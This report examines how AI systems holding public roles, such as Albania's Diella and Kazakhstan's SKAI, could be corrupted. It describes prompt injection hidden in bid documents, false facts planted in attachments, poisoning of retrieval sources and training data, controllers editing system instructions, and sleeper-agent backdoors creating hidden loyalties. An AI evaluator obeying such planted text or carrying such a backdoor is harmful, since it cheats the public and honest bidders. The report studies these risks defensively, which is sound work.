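# Anti-corruption safeguards for AI systems that hold public office

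## What corruption control is for, and what changes when the official is an AI system

An AI official is an AI system that holds a public title or a vote, or that makes or prepares decisions a public officer would otherwise make. Public bodies have begun to use such systems on tenders, grants and casework, and Albania has given one, Diella, the title of minister. Anti-corruption safeguards are the rules that keep officials from selling their decisions: duties to declare an interest and step aside, fixed award criteria, records, second signatures and criminal penalties. Lawmakers wrote nearly all of them for humans, who may want money and fear prison. An AI system has no use for money, but it works from documents written by the people whose cases it handles, and they can write those documents to mislead it.

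Suppose a town invites bids to resurface its roads, and one evaluator scores them on price, experience and safety record. A contractor with a poor safety record learns that the evaluator's brother is looking for work and offers him a job in exchange for a good safety score. The evaluator can accept, refuse, or refuse and report the offer. If the evaluator accepts, either the evaluator or the contractor could later reveal the deal, and the brother's name will be on a payroll where an investigator might find it.

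Actual schemes follow this pattern with more steps. The US Justice Department's *USAID Official and Three Corporate Executives Plead Guilty to Decade-Long Bribery Scheme* (2025) describes the case of Roderick Watson, a contracting officer at the American foreign aid agency. Company owners gave Watson cash, laptops, tickets to a suite at a basketball game, down payments on two mortgages and jobs for relatives, which the department valued at about $1 million or more. They hid much of this behind shell companies, false invoices and a false payroll entry. In return, Watson steered at least 14 contracts worth over $550 million to the companies by recommending them for awards without competition, leaking procurement information and writing good performance evaluations.

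If the town gives the scoring to a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, the contractor has no human evaluator to bribe. The contractor can instead add a line to a technical annex, in white letters on a white page, instructing any software that processes the bid to award full marks for safety. Or the contractor can falsely state that the firm passed a safety audit last year, and hope the model relies on that claim and ignores the town's own accident register. Computer Weekly's *How AI can attack corporate decision-making* reports that Matthew Sutton of the firm Advai described the hidden-instruction method at a London event in 2025. He said a bidder could use it to make the model favour one bid or ignore the others, and would not need great programming skill.

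The best models now mostly resist instructions hidden in white text. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, planted simple instructions in papers that models had to grade. The effects on most leading models were negligible, though GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, was easy to sway. False facts may be the more realistic worry. Nordqvist (2026), in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, reported on a study of some 200,000 CVs. The law firm Mintz (2026) points out that over 90% of the concealed text in that study contained no instructions, only invented skills, fictitious jobs and copied job descriptions.

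### Corruption, bribery and the planted sentence

Corruption here means the abuse of entrusted power for private gain, whoever receives it. The core of that wording comes from the campaign group Transparency International, and the Basel Institute on Governance's *What is corruption* calls it the most widely used definition. Dobson et al., in a University of Sussex working paper, add that the abuse must harm the public interest. The UN Convention against Corruption lists offences instead of defining corruption in general, as the UN's crime office, UNODC, explains.

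Bribery is the offence most relevant to the road tender. In Article 15 of the convention, the United Nations (2003) describes it as promising, offering or giving an "undue advantage" to a public official, directly or indirectly, so that the official acts or refrains from acting in the course of official duties. The advantage may go to another person, so the brother's job counts. Asking for or accepting the advantage is an offence too.

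The planted sentence fits this definition badly, because nobody receives an advantage for deciding wrongly and the convention's "public official" is always a person. Cragg, Idemudia and Best use a broader definition in *Confronting Corruption Using Integrity Pacts* that comes closer. They treat as bribery any attempt, successful or not, to get a decision on grounds other than the merits of the case. But they too have in mind someone whom the briber persuades. And if a human evaluator believed a forged safety certificate, most people would consider the evaluator defrauded rather than corrupt.

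There is still good reason to treat the planted sentence as a corruption problem. The town entrusted a power to the system, the contractor exploited that power for private gain, and the public ends up with the wrong contractor, just as it would have after a bribe. This report uses "manipulated input" as the general term for any text, data or instruction that someone has shaped to make an AI official decide wrongly in someone's favour. Counting manipulated input as corruption blurs a distinction between fraud and corruption that prosecutors need, so the report uses "bribery" only in its narrow sense.

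### The public, the official and the bidder

Economists and political scientists usually describe corruption with three parties. The public, as principal, delegates a task to an official, the agent, who has interests of their own. A bidder then pays the agent to serve the bidder instead of the public. *Accountability and Corruption* (Groop, 2013) applies this model to representative democracy, where citizens hand power to representatives who may then disregard their wishes. Because the agent knows more than the principal, the public cannot fully judge an official before the appointment (adverse selection) or watch whether the official works faithfully afterwards (moral hazard).

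*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a study of language models as advisers to politicians, keeps the principal-agent framework but finds that the knowledge gap is much wider when the agent is a model. A politician can look up a human adviser's record and affiliations but cannot inspect the material on which a company trained its model, and any bias the model has is "neither strategic nor correctable through reputational incentives". *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the framework fits AI systems more closely. Developers train these systems to optimise objectives, so the assumption that an agent calculates may suit them better than it suits people, and a designer can both restrict what the agent is able to do and shape its incentives. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models an AI agent's behaviour as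 a response to incentives without claiming that the agent wants anything. Its experiment with real models covered only 60 tasks and two models, and involved no money.

The part of the theory about restricting what an agent can do applies to AI officials more safely than the part about rewarding and punishing it. None of this work shows that a bidder could bribe a model. The three-party picture also omits an AI official's controllers, meaning anyone who builds, instructs, updates or hosts it. These controllers have ordinary human interests, and those interests may conflict. For example, a ministry and a software supplier may both control the same system and want different things from it.

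### Klitgaard's formula

The economist Robert Klitgaard condensed a great deal of practical advice into one line. Klitgaard (1998), in *International Cooperation Against Corruption*, writes it as

C = M + D − A

or corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. One tends to find corruption where somebody has monopoly power over a good, has the discretion to decide who gets it and how much, and does not have to answer for the choice. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"* objects to the formula, and nobody should take it as arithmetic: there is no unit in which discretion adds to monopoly. Klitgaard uses it as a checklist for finding the weak points of an institution, and it serves well enough for that.

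Monopoly probably grows when the official is an AI system, even if no single office looks more powerful than before. A human evaluator controls the contracts of one town, but if forty towns rent the same model from the same supplier, that model scores the bids in all forty. Wording that misleads it in one town then has a fair chance of misleading it in another.

Using an AI system to score bids reduces discretion in some parts of procurement and creates it in others. A town can write its criteria into the system's instructions and have the model apply them to every bid, and the model has no relatives to favour. The OECD's *AI in public procurement* recommends automation for the "highly rule-driven" parts of procurement, where officials have the least room for favours. But the model still has to turn forty pages of prose into an eight out of ten for experience, and no rule specifies how it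 does so. The controllers also have discretion, because they choose the model and word its instructions.

The accountability term is hard to apply to an AI system. The system can keep a full record of its inputs and outputs, which no human evaluator can do, but penalties do not deter it and it is poor at reporting attempts to corrupt it. An honest official who turns down a bribe can report the offer, and Article 8 of the convention asks states to consider making such reports easier. In the grading trials by Wanjura and colleagues, the leading models mostly did not follow a planted instruction, but they mentioned it only 1.4% of the time. A contractor whose attempt fails may therefore never be challenged over it, and can try again with the next tender.

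Klitgaard also calls corruption "a crime of calculation, not passion". A simple inequality makes the point. An official who does nothing but calculate takes a bribe b when

b > p × F

where p is the chance of getting caught and F is what the penalty would cost. Anti-corruption policy raises p and F. Put a model in the evaluator's chair and this inequality has nobody to apply to, except the controllers. The bidder's own calculation remains. It pays to plant misleading text when

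s × V > c + p × F

where s is the chance that the text changes the award, V is the profit from the contract, c is the cost of writing the text, and p and F are now the bidder's own risk and penalty. A bribe costs a good deal. A sentence in an annex costs almost nothing, so c drops out and the town has to work on s, p and F. Security researchers measure something close to s, the attack success rate: the share of manipulation attempts that change a system's output as the attacker wanted. It overstates s wherever a human catches the bad output before the award.

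### What the older safeguards were meant to prevent

Recusal means that a decision-maker withdraws from a case in which it has, or appears to have, an interest. Its purpose is to keep private ties out of public decisions. The anti-corruption resource centre U4 gives the example of a member of parliament who sits on a health reform committee and owns shares in a drug company.

An audit trail is a record that lets an outsider reconstruct what was decided, which person or system decided it, what material the decision was based on, and which rules applied. It keeps officials from hiding decisions they were bribed to make. For the same reason, the United Nations Convention against Corruption requires states to protect public spending records from falsification.

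Separation of powers here means dividing one decision among several bodies or components so that none can complete it alone. A briber then has to win over more people. Watson got around this partly by recommending the paying companies to other decision-makers.

Procurement rules require an agency to publish its criteria before bids arrive and then follow them, so that no official can tailor the criteria to suit a friend. They also give losing bidders a right of appeal, so that the people with the most reason to look for favouritism can check the decision.

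### Why a bid can act as an instruction

A language model, trained on very large amounts of writing, works by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. The text it receives before it starts to answer is the prompt. In the road tender, the prompt might begin with the town's instructions ("score this bid from 0 to 10 for safety, using these criteria") and continue with the contractor's whole bid. The software joins the two into a single stream of text and passes it to the model.

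Prompt injection is text placed in the material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack on databases, in which attackers typed commands into boxes meant for data. Engineers fixed that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it could never run a customer's name as a command. A language model has no such separate channel and only predicts the next token, so David C doubts that anyone will ever remove the weakness completely. The article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component tricked into using its authority by someone who has none.

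The text does not have to be visible to a person. Masnick and Moody, in *prompt injection*, a collection of Techdirt posts, quote a warning from the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel that an AI assistant summarising a legal brief reads the file's whole text layer, including white letters on white paper. The text also does not have to look like an order. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two current AI assistants a five-question algebra quiz whose file held a sixth problem that did not appear on the page, and both assistants solved all six.

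In content substitution, the attacker places a false but ordinary-looking fact where the model will use it instead of the official record. The attack doesn't require any instruction to the model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* (Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) gives the example of an applicant for municipal aid whose income is too high to qualify. The applicant declares the true income on the official form but puts a lower figure in an attachment. If the model's summary reports the lower figure, the attack has worked, although the official record remains correct.

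### Four routes into the decision

Submitting a document is the easiest way to manipulate the system, because the bidder needs no access beyond the right to apply. For this reason, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats every grant application as a document under an adversary's control. Cisneros-González and colleagues placed their attacks in visible text, form fields, attachments, table cells and hidden text or metadata. A manipulated bid normally affects only the tender it was submitted for.

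Before answering, many systems also fetch emails, web pages or database entries and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. IST's *Expert Analysis*, which summarises an Alan Turing Institute article, warns that attackers can hide instructions in such sources. A contractor could plant a flattering safety report on a trade website and keep anything suspicious out of the bid itself. The report would then influence every tender in which the system fetched that page, and an investigator would have trouble tracing it to the contractor.

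Training data is the text developers used to produce the model. Someone who added enough slanted material to it might bias the model's decisions for as long as it stayed in use. The evidence for this route in public office is thin. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* shows that users cannot inspect training data and that biases change between versions without notice. An official would therefore struggle to notice a deliberate bias, but these findings don't show that anyone has created one.

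Someone who controls an AI official's instructions can corrupt its decisions without deceiving the model. In Cisneros-González and colleagues' test system, the eligibility criteria and internal rules were in the system prompt, the part of the prompt that the operator writes. In the road tender, anyone with permission to edit that text could cut the weight of the safety record from thirty points to five, and the model would correctly apply the new weight. This route is the closest to traditional corruption because it depends on a person who holds entrusted power and can take a bribe.

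### Four degrees of office

How much damage any of these routes can do depends on what the system is allowed to decide. AI officials differ widely on this, and four degrees cover most cases:

1. *Giving information.* The system answers questions about a procedure. This is the lower edge of the term: a wrong answer can cost someone a deadline, but an officer still handles the case.
2. *Preparing a file for a human.* The system summarises the documents, checks them against the requirements and proposes an outcome, which an officer accepts or changes.
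3. *Voting beside humans.* The system has a vote on a board. On a board of five that decides by majority, its vote settles the matter only when the other four split evenly.
4. *Deciding alone.* The system's output takes effect without anyone's approval, though a person may be able to appeal afterwards.

Cisneros-González and colleagues see public administrations moving quickly from using AI to give information to using it to prepare files. Red.es, a Spanish public body, uses AI to summarise the technical reports that support grant claims and to check their coherence before an officer validates them. The officer's signature protects less than it seems to, because the attacker targets the material the officer relies on. A busy officer who sees "all requirements met" may not reopen the file. It is uncertain how often that happens, and the same researchers caution that public-sector evidence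 does not support assuming that officers always defer to the AI.

An AI system's formal title is a poor guide to how much of an office it holds, because a system with a grand title may only answer questions and an untitled one may do most of an evaluator's work. A National Law Review article on US government contracts lists signs that an evaluator has used AI on a proposal, such as abrupt changes of style, generic summaries and scraps of prompt-like text in the evaluator's notes.

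## AI systems in public roles today and what they actually decide

Albania calls an AI system a minister, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund lists another as a voting member of its board. Official accounts contain no record of the Albanian system awarding a contract or the Kazakh one casting a vote. Most AI systems that already affect public money and court cases have no title and work on files that a human then signs.

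### Diella, from chatbot to minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. The government's information agency, AKSHI, developed it with OpenAI language models that Microsoft supplied (prosecutors have since brought a criminal case against its developers). People asked it about public services and it directed them to the right one. Semini (2025) reported in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* that it had helped users with about a million inquiries and documents by that September. But e-Albania's existing software still produced the documents, so Diella was only giving information, which is the lowest of the four degrees of office.

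On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister in the new cabinet and said it would help make public tenders "100% free of corruption". The government planned to hand procurement over to it gradually. A week later parliament watched a three-minute speech by Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional Albanian dress. The script included the line "I am not here to replace people but to help them". Opposition members believed the government would use Diella to hide corruption, though Semini points out that they did not explain how. They banged on their tables during the session, which ended after 25 minutes, and boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

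Diella's legal basis is weaker than its title suggests. Under a decree of 19 September 2025, Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of a virtual ministry called Diella. Kayser-Bril quotes the decree in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* and concludes that the system is not really part of the government. The quoted wording gives the software no power of its own, and Rama can presumably overrule Diella, change it or switch it off.

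Appointing an AI system to a public role can mean little in practice, as Romania's experience shows. In March 2023, its government introduced Ion as "the world's first AI councilor", which was supposed to analyse and summarise what citizens wanted. According to Kayser-Bril, the prime minister's live conversation with Ion turned out to be staged, and by early 2025 the project's website no longer responded.

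### Whether Diella has awarded a contract

It almost certainly has not. In November 2026, fourteen months after the appointment, Rama still described Diella's work on tenders in the future tense.

On 10 November Rama told a forum in Paris that Albania was aiming for public procurement run entirely with AI, according to 24 ore's *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi* (2026). A week later the government presented a new model of central purchasing. The Media and Information Agency's official account of the event, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, reports that Rama stressed that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions. He also said that the government was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system, and that Diella was being prepared to offer solutions at each stage. Since Diella was still being prepared for this work,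 it is unlikely to have decided any tenders, though the government has not explicitly said that it has awarded none.

The timetable supports the same conclusion. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gives the autumn of "next year" as the target for bringing AI into procurement. The statement is undated, but she made it at the signing of a six-month support agreement with UNOPS, the UN's procurement arm, and UNOPS was still assisting Albania's purchasing body in November 2026. That suggests the agreement was signed in 2026 and the target is autumn 2027.

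Diella, which still has the title of minister, introduced the purchasing model in a video message, 24 ore reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). The same day, Kokonozi (2026) reported for the public broadcaster, in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, that a second assistant, called Gjoni, would soon join Diella in procurement.

Rama's two statements, made a week apart, seem to conflict. They are consistent if AI does all the preparatory work and a person signs the award. Diella could still be powerful in that role. Rama said Diella would supervise technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of bids, and whoever writes the specifications often determines which firms can bid at all.

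One part of the plan would make manipulation harder by having Diella compile a virtual file on each firm from more than 40 public registers. Businesses would no longer attach certificates to their bids, so a contractor could not submit a false tax certificate. This would prevent some content substitution if the registers are accurate, but not in the technical offer, which the bidder would still write.

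If Albanian tenders become cleaner, it will be hard to say how much Diella contributed, because some measures improved before it was involved. According to Rama, procedures without prior notice or competition fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and 23% of contracts had a single bidder in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These figures don't establish that the competition was honest, since colluding firms can submit losing bids to a rigged tender, but they are the baseline for any later claim about Diella's effect.

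### SKAI's seat on the Kazakh fund's board

Samruk-Kazyna manages the Kazakh state's holdings in companies such as the oil and gas group KazMunayGas and the telecoms operator Kazakhtelecom. The government is its only shareholder and elects its board. In *First in the Region* (2025), published on 2 October, the fund introduced SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights. Khodjayev (2025) reported in *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights* that SKAI would join its first meeting "under a testing regime", which the fund's announcement did not mention.

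*Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) describes that first meeting. SKAI's contribution was to report that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had reached 721 billion tenge in nine months, 75% more than a year earlier, and to forecast that the fund would comfortably beat its annual plan. A finance department could have provided the same information. The government also said SKAI could generate "recommendations and decisions on each agenda item", but it did not report a vote.

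One comparison in that account looks wrong. It gives 7,227 contracts with 497 producers for 2025, but only 414 contracts with 516 producers for the same months of 2024, which would mean fewer contracts than producers. This may just be a typing error, but an outsider cannot tell whether it came from SKAI, its data or the press office.

The public record for the rest of 2025 mainly covers SKAI's attendance. *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, lists SKAI as present at six of the seven meetings held after its election on 26 September. The board decides by simple majority, but the chapter's tables do not show how anyone voted. The board had seven members for most of that period, and with that number SKAI's vote would have settled a decision only if the six humans had split three to three.

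The board held 21 meetings in 2025, only five of them in person. At the other 16, members voted by absentee ballot. SKAI took part in six meetings, so at least one of them must have been an absentee vote. Somebody presumably had to fill in or send a ballot on its behalf, and that person could have decided what the ballot said.

SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, AlemLLM. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, it analyses regulations, board decisions since 2008 and other material the fund has accumulated. It runs on a supercomputer developed by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. The fund presents this as a security measure because the data stay in the country, and it does make the system harder for outsiders to reach. But a board is supposed to supervise managers, and SKAI depends on those managers' organisation for both its data and its computer.

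### Whether Kazakh law counts SKAI as a director

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a page of its sustainability report, lists eight board members, including SKAI. A footnote beside SKAI's name states that it is the first AI system on a board in Central Asia and that its data never leave the fund's premises, but does not explain its legal position. The page gives the number of independent directors as four, all of them human, although the fund had announced SKAI as an independent member. *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors*, a December 2025 notice from the stock exchange KASE, also gives the total as eight, stating that the board "consists of eight people".

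Unicase Law Firm's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) quotes Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, which allows only a "natural person", meaning a human being, to be a director. When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, Samruk-Kazyna pointed to Article 8(1) of the special law on the fund, under which the sole shareholder elects the board. Unicase replies that this rule does not determine who is eligible to be a director. The general company law also still applies to the fund wherever the special law makes no rule of its own.

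Unicase's argument seems stronger. The fund's sustainability report states that its criteria for electing directors follow the joint-stock company law, which requires a director to be human. Unicase does not call the appointment unlawful, though, and focuses on procedure. Directors may not delegate their functions, but people have to upload SKAI's documents, set up its participation and perhaps sign its ballots, and a court might regard this as delegation. Unicase advises investors to get written assurances of compensation in case a decision SKAI took part in turns out to be invalid.

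A court may never review the decisions of SKAI's board. According to Unicase, only two kinds of people can challenge a board decision: a director who voted against it or did not take part, and a shareholder whose interests it harms. The only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI and also elects the other directors.

There is little record of SKAI's later activity. The fund's website still listed it as a board member in August 2026. On 27 August, the board discussed financial results and support for domestic producers, the latter having been the subject of SKAI's debut. The chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, presented the results. Kazpravda.kz's *Олжас Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026) reported on the meeting without mentioning SKAI, though this does not prove that it was absent.

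Zhakupov had called SKAI's appointment "a quantum leap". On 1 December 2026 the government put Zhenis Kassymbek in charge of the fund, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised its corruption, bureaucracy and ineffective boards of directors. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports Tokayev's complaint that the fund writes its own procurement rules, does the buying and checks its own compliance. Deals between companies inside the group made up 57% of its purchases without competition. SKAI had one vote among eight and could not have changed this arrangement, so it would be unfair to blame it. But the fund's accounts of SKAI's first months mention no warning from it about the problem, although a system with every board decision since 2008 in its files should be good at finding such patterns.

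### An adviser to the Emirati cabinet

In June 2025, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become a nonvoting, advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Ministers can ignore its advice, so the system would prepare material for decisions that humans make. It is unclear what, if anything, the cabinet has done on its advice since the planned start.

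Abu Dhabi already had a model for this in business. Unicase Law Firm describes Aiden Insight, an AI system that holds an observer's seat on the board of the investment group International Holding Company. It follows the discussion, picks out themes and offers analysis. Because an observer doesn't vote, nobody has to sign a ballot for it, which avoids most of the legal trouble over SKAI. Someone could still slant the documents on which it bases its advice.

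### Systems that prepare files for a human

Brazil's labour courts use Galileu, a generative AI tool from the regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul. It reads the worker's claim and the employer's defence, sets out the points in dispute and helps to draft the judgment. The judge can rewrite or discard the draft. Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted rules in 2025 under which judges remain responsible for rulings they prepare with AI. Both main documents Galileu reads come from parties who want to win, and people have already tried to manipulate the tool.

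Courts tend to measure AI drafting tools by the time they save, which does not show whether judges catch slanted drafts. It would be more useful to record the share of drafts that judges change in substance, and why.

Spain's Red.es also leaves the last step of its AI-assisted grant checks to an officer. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 covers administrative acts that involve no direct human intervention. Before an agency automates such an act, it must name the body responsible for programming, supervising and, where appropriate, auditing the system, and the body that will handle appeals. If an officer validates every result, the rule probably does not apply. The officer's check is meant to protect applicants, but it may exempt the agency from duties that would also protect them.

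Samruk-Kazyna's use of AI extends well beyond SKAI's board seat. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, the fund reports that more than 35 AI agents are at work in areas that include procurement, finance and investment. It plans to extend them to its companies from 2026, and wants up to 70% of decisions to have AI support within two years. The fund does not define "support". If it means that an agent summarises the offers before a manager picks one, these agents, which hold no office, will influence far more contracts than SKAI's vote does.

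### AI as a watchdog over people

Other systems check human decisions without making any. Brazil's federal auditors use ALICE to scan newly published tender documents for signs of trouble, such as conditions that shut out competitors. ALICE sends them warnings, and they decide whether to investigate. In China, electronic bidding platforms compare the bids in a tender for signs of collusion: long passages of matching text, the same unusual mistakes, or files that came from one computer. Some platforms also look for evaluators whose scores suspiciously favour one firm.

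In terms of Klitgaard's formula, a watchdog of this kind adds accountability without changing discretion. Its mistakes also do less harm than those of a system that scores bids. If a corrupt official words a tender so that ALICE misses the problem, losing bidders and auditors can still object, whereas a bidder who deceives a scoring system may win the contract. But someone has to act on a watchdog's warnings, and officials who do not want to know about a problem can leave them unread.

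### Deployments by degree of office

| Degree of office | System and status in late 2026 | What it reads | Who can override it | Publicly known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | Diella on e-Albania, launched January 2025 | Users' questions | Users can go to the service directly | About a million inquiries and documents by September 2025 |
| Preparing a file | Diella in procurement, still in preparation | Planned: more than 40 public registers, and bids | Human decision-makers, by the government's account | No known contract award |
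| Preparing a file | UAE cabinet adviser, due to start in January 2026 | Unclear | Ministers | No known effect on a decision |
| Preparing a file | Galileu, in use in Brazil's labour courts | Claims and defences | The judge | Draft judgments; how often judges correct them is unclear |
| Preparing a file | Red.es grant checks, in use in Spain | Technical reports behind grant claims | The validating officer | Summaries and coherence checks; error rate unclear |
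| Voting beside humans | SKAI, on the fund's board since September 2025 | Regulations, board decisions since 2008, other fund records | The other directors, by majority | Six meetings in 2025; no known individual vote |
| Deciding alone | None of these systems | – | – | – |
| Watchdog, outside the scale | ALICE in Brazil; bid screening in China | Tender documents; bids and evaluators' scores | Auditors and procurement authorities | Warnings that humans may or may not follow up |

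## Does an AI official remove corruption or move it to those who control the system?

Supporters and critics of AI officials agree that the software itself gains nothing from a bribe. Supporters think that a dishonest bidder has no one left to bribe once software evaluates the bids. Critics expect the bidder to bribe whoever built the software, wrote its criteria or can change its instructions.

### A minister with no cousins

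Edi Rama introduced Diella, Albania's AI minister, as impervious to bribes, threats and attempts to curry favour, according to a Reuters report in Public Radio of Armenia's *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025). Channels Television quotes him as saying that Diella needs no pay and has no personal interests or cousins, "because cousins are a big issue in Albania". *Albania, Europe's laboratory where AI combats (or hides) corruption* reports that Diella's script in parliament included the line "My loyalty is mathematical" and said the avatar had no relatives to favour and no friends to award contracts to.

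The serious argument behind the joke about cousins is that an AI official has no personal ties to exploit. In the road tender, the contractor got to the evaluator through a brother who needed work. A language model has no family that someone could hire or threaten, and no bank account for a shell company to pay into. Its immunity to threats matters in a country where prosecutors believe that a bidder's rivals had him kidnapped. It can also apply the same written criteria to the first bid of the morning and the last one on a Friday, and the ministry can store every input and output. The Kazakh fund's SKAI also has years of past board decisions to draw on, which ought to make it harder to treat two similar cases differently without anyone noticing.

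All of this is true of the software, but it doesn't follow that tenders will be "100% free of corruption". Rama himself says people will still make the final decisions, and those people can favor their relatives.

### What happens when officials lose discretion

No one has yet measured corruption before and after an AI system took over an evaluator's job. The closest evidence comes from economists who studied what happened when governments put tenders online or changed how much freedom officials had. Their findings give Rama's side some support.

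In *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?*, Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues (2016) studied public works in India and Indonesia. Regions in both countries moved their tenders online at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that had not. Online tendering lets a distant firm find and bid for a contract without meeting the local official. The researchers found no evidence that governments paid lower prices, but road quality improved in India, projects in Indonesia finished with less delay, and winners were more likely to come from outside the region. Better firms seem to have won contracts once local contacts mattered less.

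Hungary increased officials' discretion when it removed outside oversight from procurement below a certain contract value. *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024) found that this raised prices and sent contracts to less productive firms. Agencies also set the estimated value of contracts just low enough to escape oversight. If AI is used only above or below a threshold, officials may likewise move contracts to the other side of it.

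*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite result from a field experiment with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. The officers bought ordinary goods such as stationery, whose prices are easy to compare, and normally needed approval from government accountants for almost everything. The researchers gave some officers more autonomy, including cash they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents an accountant could demand. Those officers paid 9% less for goods of the same quality. The savings were larger where the accountant tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Tight control over the officers had therefore been making purchases more expensive, largely because of the accountants who exercised it.

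These studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because the reforms changed different things. Online tendering in India and Indonesia opened bidding to more firms. The Hungarian reform removed a check. In Punjab, the rules had shifted power from the officer to the accountant, who used it badly. An AI evaluator that scores bids by fixed criteria resembles online tendering if it helps outside firms compete, and the Punjab case if it shifts power from evaluators to whoever maintains the system. The comparison is limited because none of these studies involved AI and price is only an indirect measure of corruption.

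### The people behind the software

People can still profit from corruption when the official is an AI. Kayser-Bril, writing for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that Diella could make life easier for a corrupt government. Rigging a tender usually requires officials and firms to collude, and any of them may talk. A system that nobody can audit removes much of that risk, because someone can change the code or slant the training data so that a favoured firm wins, leaving no trace of a deal. Kayser-Bril adds that Rama is innocent until proven guilty, and the article offers no evidence that anyone has manipulated Diella in this way.

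Transparency International's working paper *The Corruption Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Köbis, Starke and Edward-Gill, 2022), published before Diella existed, describes how people in power can abuse AI systems for private gain. They can design a system to be corrupt, exploit weaknesses in one designed honestly, or use an ordinary system for corrupt ends. U4 gives a hypothetical example in which a politician manipulates a system's inputs, or uses its outputs, to favour allies' businesses over their competitors.

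The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) makes a related but more cautious argument. It accepts that humans will formally decide, but expects Diella to sort, rank and frame the information they use. These countless "micro-decisions" would steer the outcome without any politician overseeing them. The institute asks how anyone could trace them, and warns of hackers and dependence on foreign suppliers. It does not claim that bribes will shift to the people who control the system, but its argument explains why such a shift would be hard to see, since a bribed controller would only have to influence the sorting.

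The inequality for a calculating official, b > p × F, shows what is at stake. Suppose a firm wants to win n tenders, each worth a profit of V. With a separate human committee for each one, it has to corrupt n committees, and any member of any of them may report it. If one system scores all the bids, the firm can pay a single controller for a change that raises its chance of winning each tender by s. It can then afford to offer up to

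b = n × s × V

If a firm bids for 20 tenders, each worth €500,000 in profit, a 30-point rise in its chance of winning each one raises its expected profit by €3 million. The bribe it can afford grows with the number of tenders, but a prison sentence does not grow at the same rate, so only a higher p can make up the difference. That probability may well be higher than for an old-fashioned bribe, because an edit to a system's instructions can leave a dated record with a name on it. It will be lower if the controller also keeps the records.

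### Altered instructions, poisoned data and hidden loyalties

The simplest ways for a controller to favour a firm need no technical skill. Someone who sets the award criteria can require a certificate that only one firm holds. Someone who edits the system's instructions can change the weight of a criterion, as in the road tender, or instruct it to give weight to "experience with this ministry", which sounds reasonable but helps the current supplier.

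Poisoning the training data takes more effort, but less than one might expect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on data that included planted documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a trigger phrase, at every model size tested. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents would be enough for the subtler task of making a model quietly prefer one contractor.

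A hidden loyalty is a preference for a person or firm that a developer has trained into a model and that appears only under certain conditions. The closest demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In a tender, the trigger could be a company's name or an odd phrase in its bid. An AI evaluator with such a loyalty would pass ordinary tests because it would score every other firm fairly. However, the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, and no one has found a hidden loyalty in a system that holds public office.

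The cruder methods are more plausible for Diella. AKSHI built it on OpenAI's models, so the agency had no role in their original training data. Its staff would have had far easier access to Diella's instructions, connected databases and settings. Outsiders can't check any of these. According to DW, the government offered no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision after its debut as minister.

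### The AKSHI case

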